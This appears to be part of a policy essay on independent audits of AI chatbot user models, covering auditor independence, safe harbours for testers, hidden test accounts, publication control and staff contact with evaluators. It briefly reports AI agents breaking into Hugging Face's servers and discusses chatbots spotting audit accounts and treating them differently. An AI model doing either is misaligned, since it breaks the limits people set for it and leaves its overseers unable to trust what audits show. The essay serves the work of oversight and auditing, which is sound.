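AI companies currently choose their evaluators, as Reuters notes, and often pay them. Because they are handing over sensitive material, they want people they trust who understand the technology, and nobody else has offered to pay. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results.

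That last rule is necessary but doesn't go far enough. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, whatever the terms of the current contract. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending on any single client, disclose their financial ties, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. In other fields, the usual warning sign is a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors might struggle to stay below that because there are so few leading AI companies. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

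Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but some recent arrangements would be hard to reconcile with such rules. Anthropic's evaluators include Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture could still do rigorous work, but it would have more to lose from a damning report than a charity would. At OpenAI, Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks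 Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They warn that audits of companies' social and environmental records often have standards so vague that a certificate shows very little. An audit of a user model that only confirmed "responsible personalisation" would have the same fault.

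Companies can also misuse a sound method. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action over how it had collected its images of faces. An operator could likewise publish an excellent accuracy score for an inference it should never have drawn. Raji and colleagues also cite the case of HireVue, a hiring-software company that hired a consultancy to audit it and could shape what the public learned because it controlled publication.

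A regulator could collect a fee from all operators and assign the auditors itself, so that an auditor's next contract wouldn't depend on a favorable report. But public bodies miss things too. Until 2019, the US standards agency's regular test of facial recognition didn't measure differences between demographic groups. When it did, it found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white people. Raji and colleagues add that public inspectors are short of staff and tend to act on complaints or signs of risk instead of inspecting everyone. That would work badly for user models, because people don't complain about conclusions they have never seen.

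### Testers who haven't asked permission

Most platforms' terms forbid fake users, so anyone who tests a system without permission risks a lawsuit or a ban. Operators have good reasons for these terms, since spammers, fraudsters and companies that copy chatbots' answers to train their own models all use automated accounts. Operators can't easily tell those accounts from ones run by university researchers.

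Account bans especially disrupt audits of memory. To check whether a deletion worked by OpenAI's deadline, an auditor needs an account that stays open for more than 30 days, so a suspension before then ruins the test.

Computer security has a partial answer in the *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised to treat such research as authorised under US computer crime law and to waive any terms of service that conflicted with it. Testers had to use only their own accounts, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential until OpenAI allowed their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

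The policy covers security flaws, which would surely include a chatbot revealing one user's deleted details to another, but probably not one wrongly concluding that Ruth is moving to Leeds. The confidentiality rule would also suit an auditor badly. Confidentiality makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw before the company fixes it, but few people could exploit an incomplete memory page, and users would benefit from learning about it at once.

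Brundage and colleagues propose a wider safe harbour for good-faith safety research. It would protect testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits if they disclosed findings responsibly and didn't misuse sensitive information. It wouldn't give blanket immunity, so a tester might have to prove afterwards that they had met the conditions. AI companies could promise most of this on their websites without waiting for a law.

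The protection would cover testing under disclosed rules, and an operator might reasonably ask testers to register their accounts so that it can tell them from spammers. But the operator would then know which accounts to treat well. The tester could instead give a list of the accounts to a regulator or a university beforehand and reveal it after the audit.

### Recognised tests and changing products

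Even unregistered accounts can look odd, especially if the invented users reveal as much as those in *FORGETMENOT* did, and the operator's software or the model might detect this. The agents that Lim and Neo tested rarely seemed suspicious, but those conversations began with real users' messages, which most audits don't have.

For other kinds of audit, Brundage and colleagues recommend a sealed environment where the company can't watch the tests. They also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions. Neither measure helps much in auditing user models, because the function being tested is keeping what the user said. A chatbot cut off from its usual memory and advertising systems would not be the product the public uses.

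An auditor could instead test for special treatment by telling the operator about one set of accounts and keeping an identical set secret. If the chatbot repeats deleted details in 10 per cent of the declared accounts and 20 per cent of the secret ones, the operator is treating them differently, by design or because of some filter. About 200 accounts in each set would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size. But if both sets look like bots to the operator, the auditor will find no gap. In that case, records from a consenting panel would provide a further comparison.

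An accurate audit can also go out of date. OpenAI has recently changed ChatGPT's memory about once a year, while the regular audits under Adam's Law are two years apart. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change a system without changing its model, for instance by altering its filters, memory or personalisation. They want each audit to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes.

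Auditors would also check the parts of a system that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. For a user model, this might mean reviewing once a year who approves new inferences, taking a fresh inventory whenever the operator rebuilds memory or adds an advertising format, and planting and deleting details in a few test accounts every week. The weekly tests would cost little and could show the auditor that something had changed.

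Businesses already complain of endless audits, and the complaint is fair if every small update starts a new one. Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to invalidate an earlier finding. An operator and its auditor could settle some of this beforehand, for example by agreeing that a new source of signals for the age classifier counts as a major change and new wording on the memory page doesn't.

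### Who controls publication

AI companies want to see audit findings before the public does, partly so they can correct errors and fix faults. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to make repairs before publication. If a chatbot leaks users' details, a short delay protects users while the company fixes the leak.

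Companies have asked to control what auditors publish, not only to delay it. Sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Another excerpt exempted results from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology. That exemption could cover much of what an auditor learns about ChatGPT from test accounts, but not what the logs contain. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators. Yet Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

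The terms have since improved for some evaluators. According to NDTV, Anthropic has three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the other two, including METR at the highest, can publish without it, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

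Redaction could be a bigger problem for user models than these terms suggest, because an auditor's finding is sometimes itself a trade secret. If ChatGPT's advertising system gave extra weight to signs of financial distress, for example, that weighting would be both a trade secret and the report's most important finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. Under Adam's Law, one of the operator's own officers certifies the summary instead.

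### What employees may tell an auditor

Auditors also learn from staff. An engineer might mention a "likely mover" score that is not on any official list. How safely employees can talk to outsiders became a subject of public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.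 He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers said they feared their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. OpenAI insists that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. It has not published the evidence, citing the privacy of employment matters.

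Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't discuss, and a company has to be able to punish real leaks. But employees at any AI company now know that people who dealt with an outside evaluator lost their jobs over how they handled information, and they don't know what those people did. That is enough to make a cautious engineer say less to an auditor.

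The agreements OpenAI announced in November put some terms of access in writing. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the ones who can point out an assessor's blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

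Clear rules protect employees, who then know whom they may talk to. But an auditor compiling an inventory of user models may need to hear from someone nobody thought to approve, such as an engineer on the advertising team who built a score the chatbot team has never heard of. The auditor could ask for whole teams to be approved and put the same questions to everyone, so that no single person stands out as the source.
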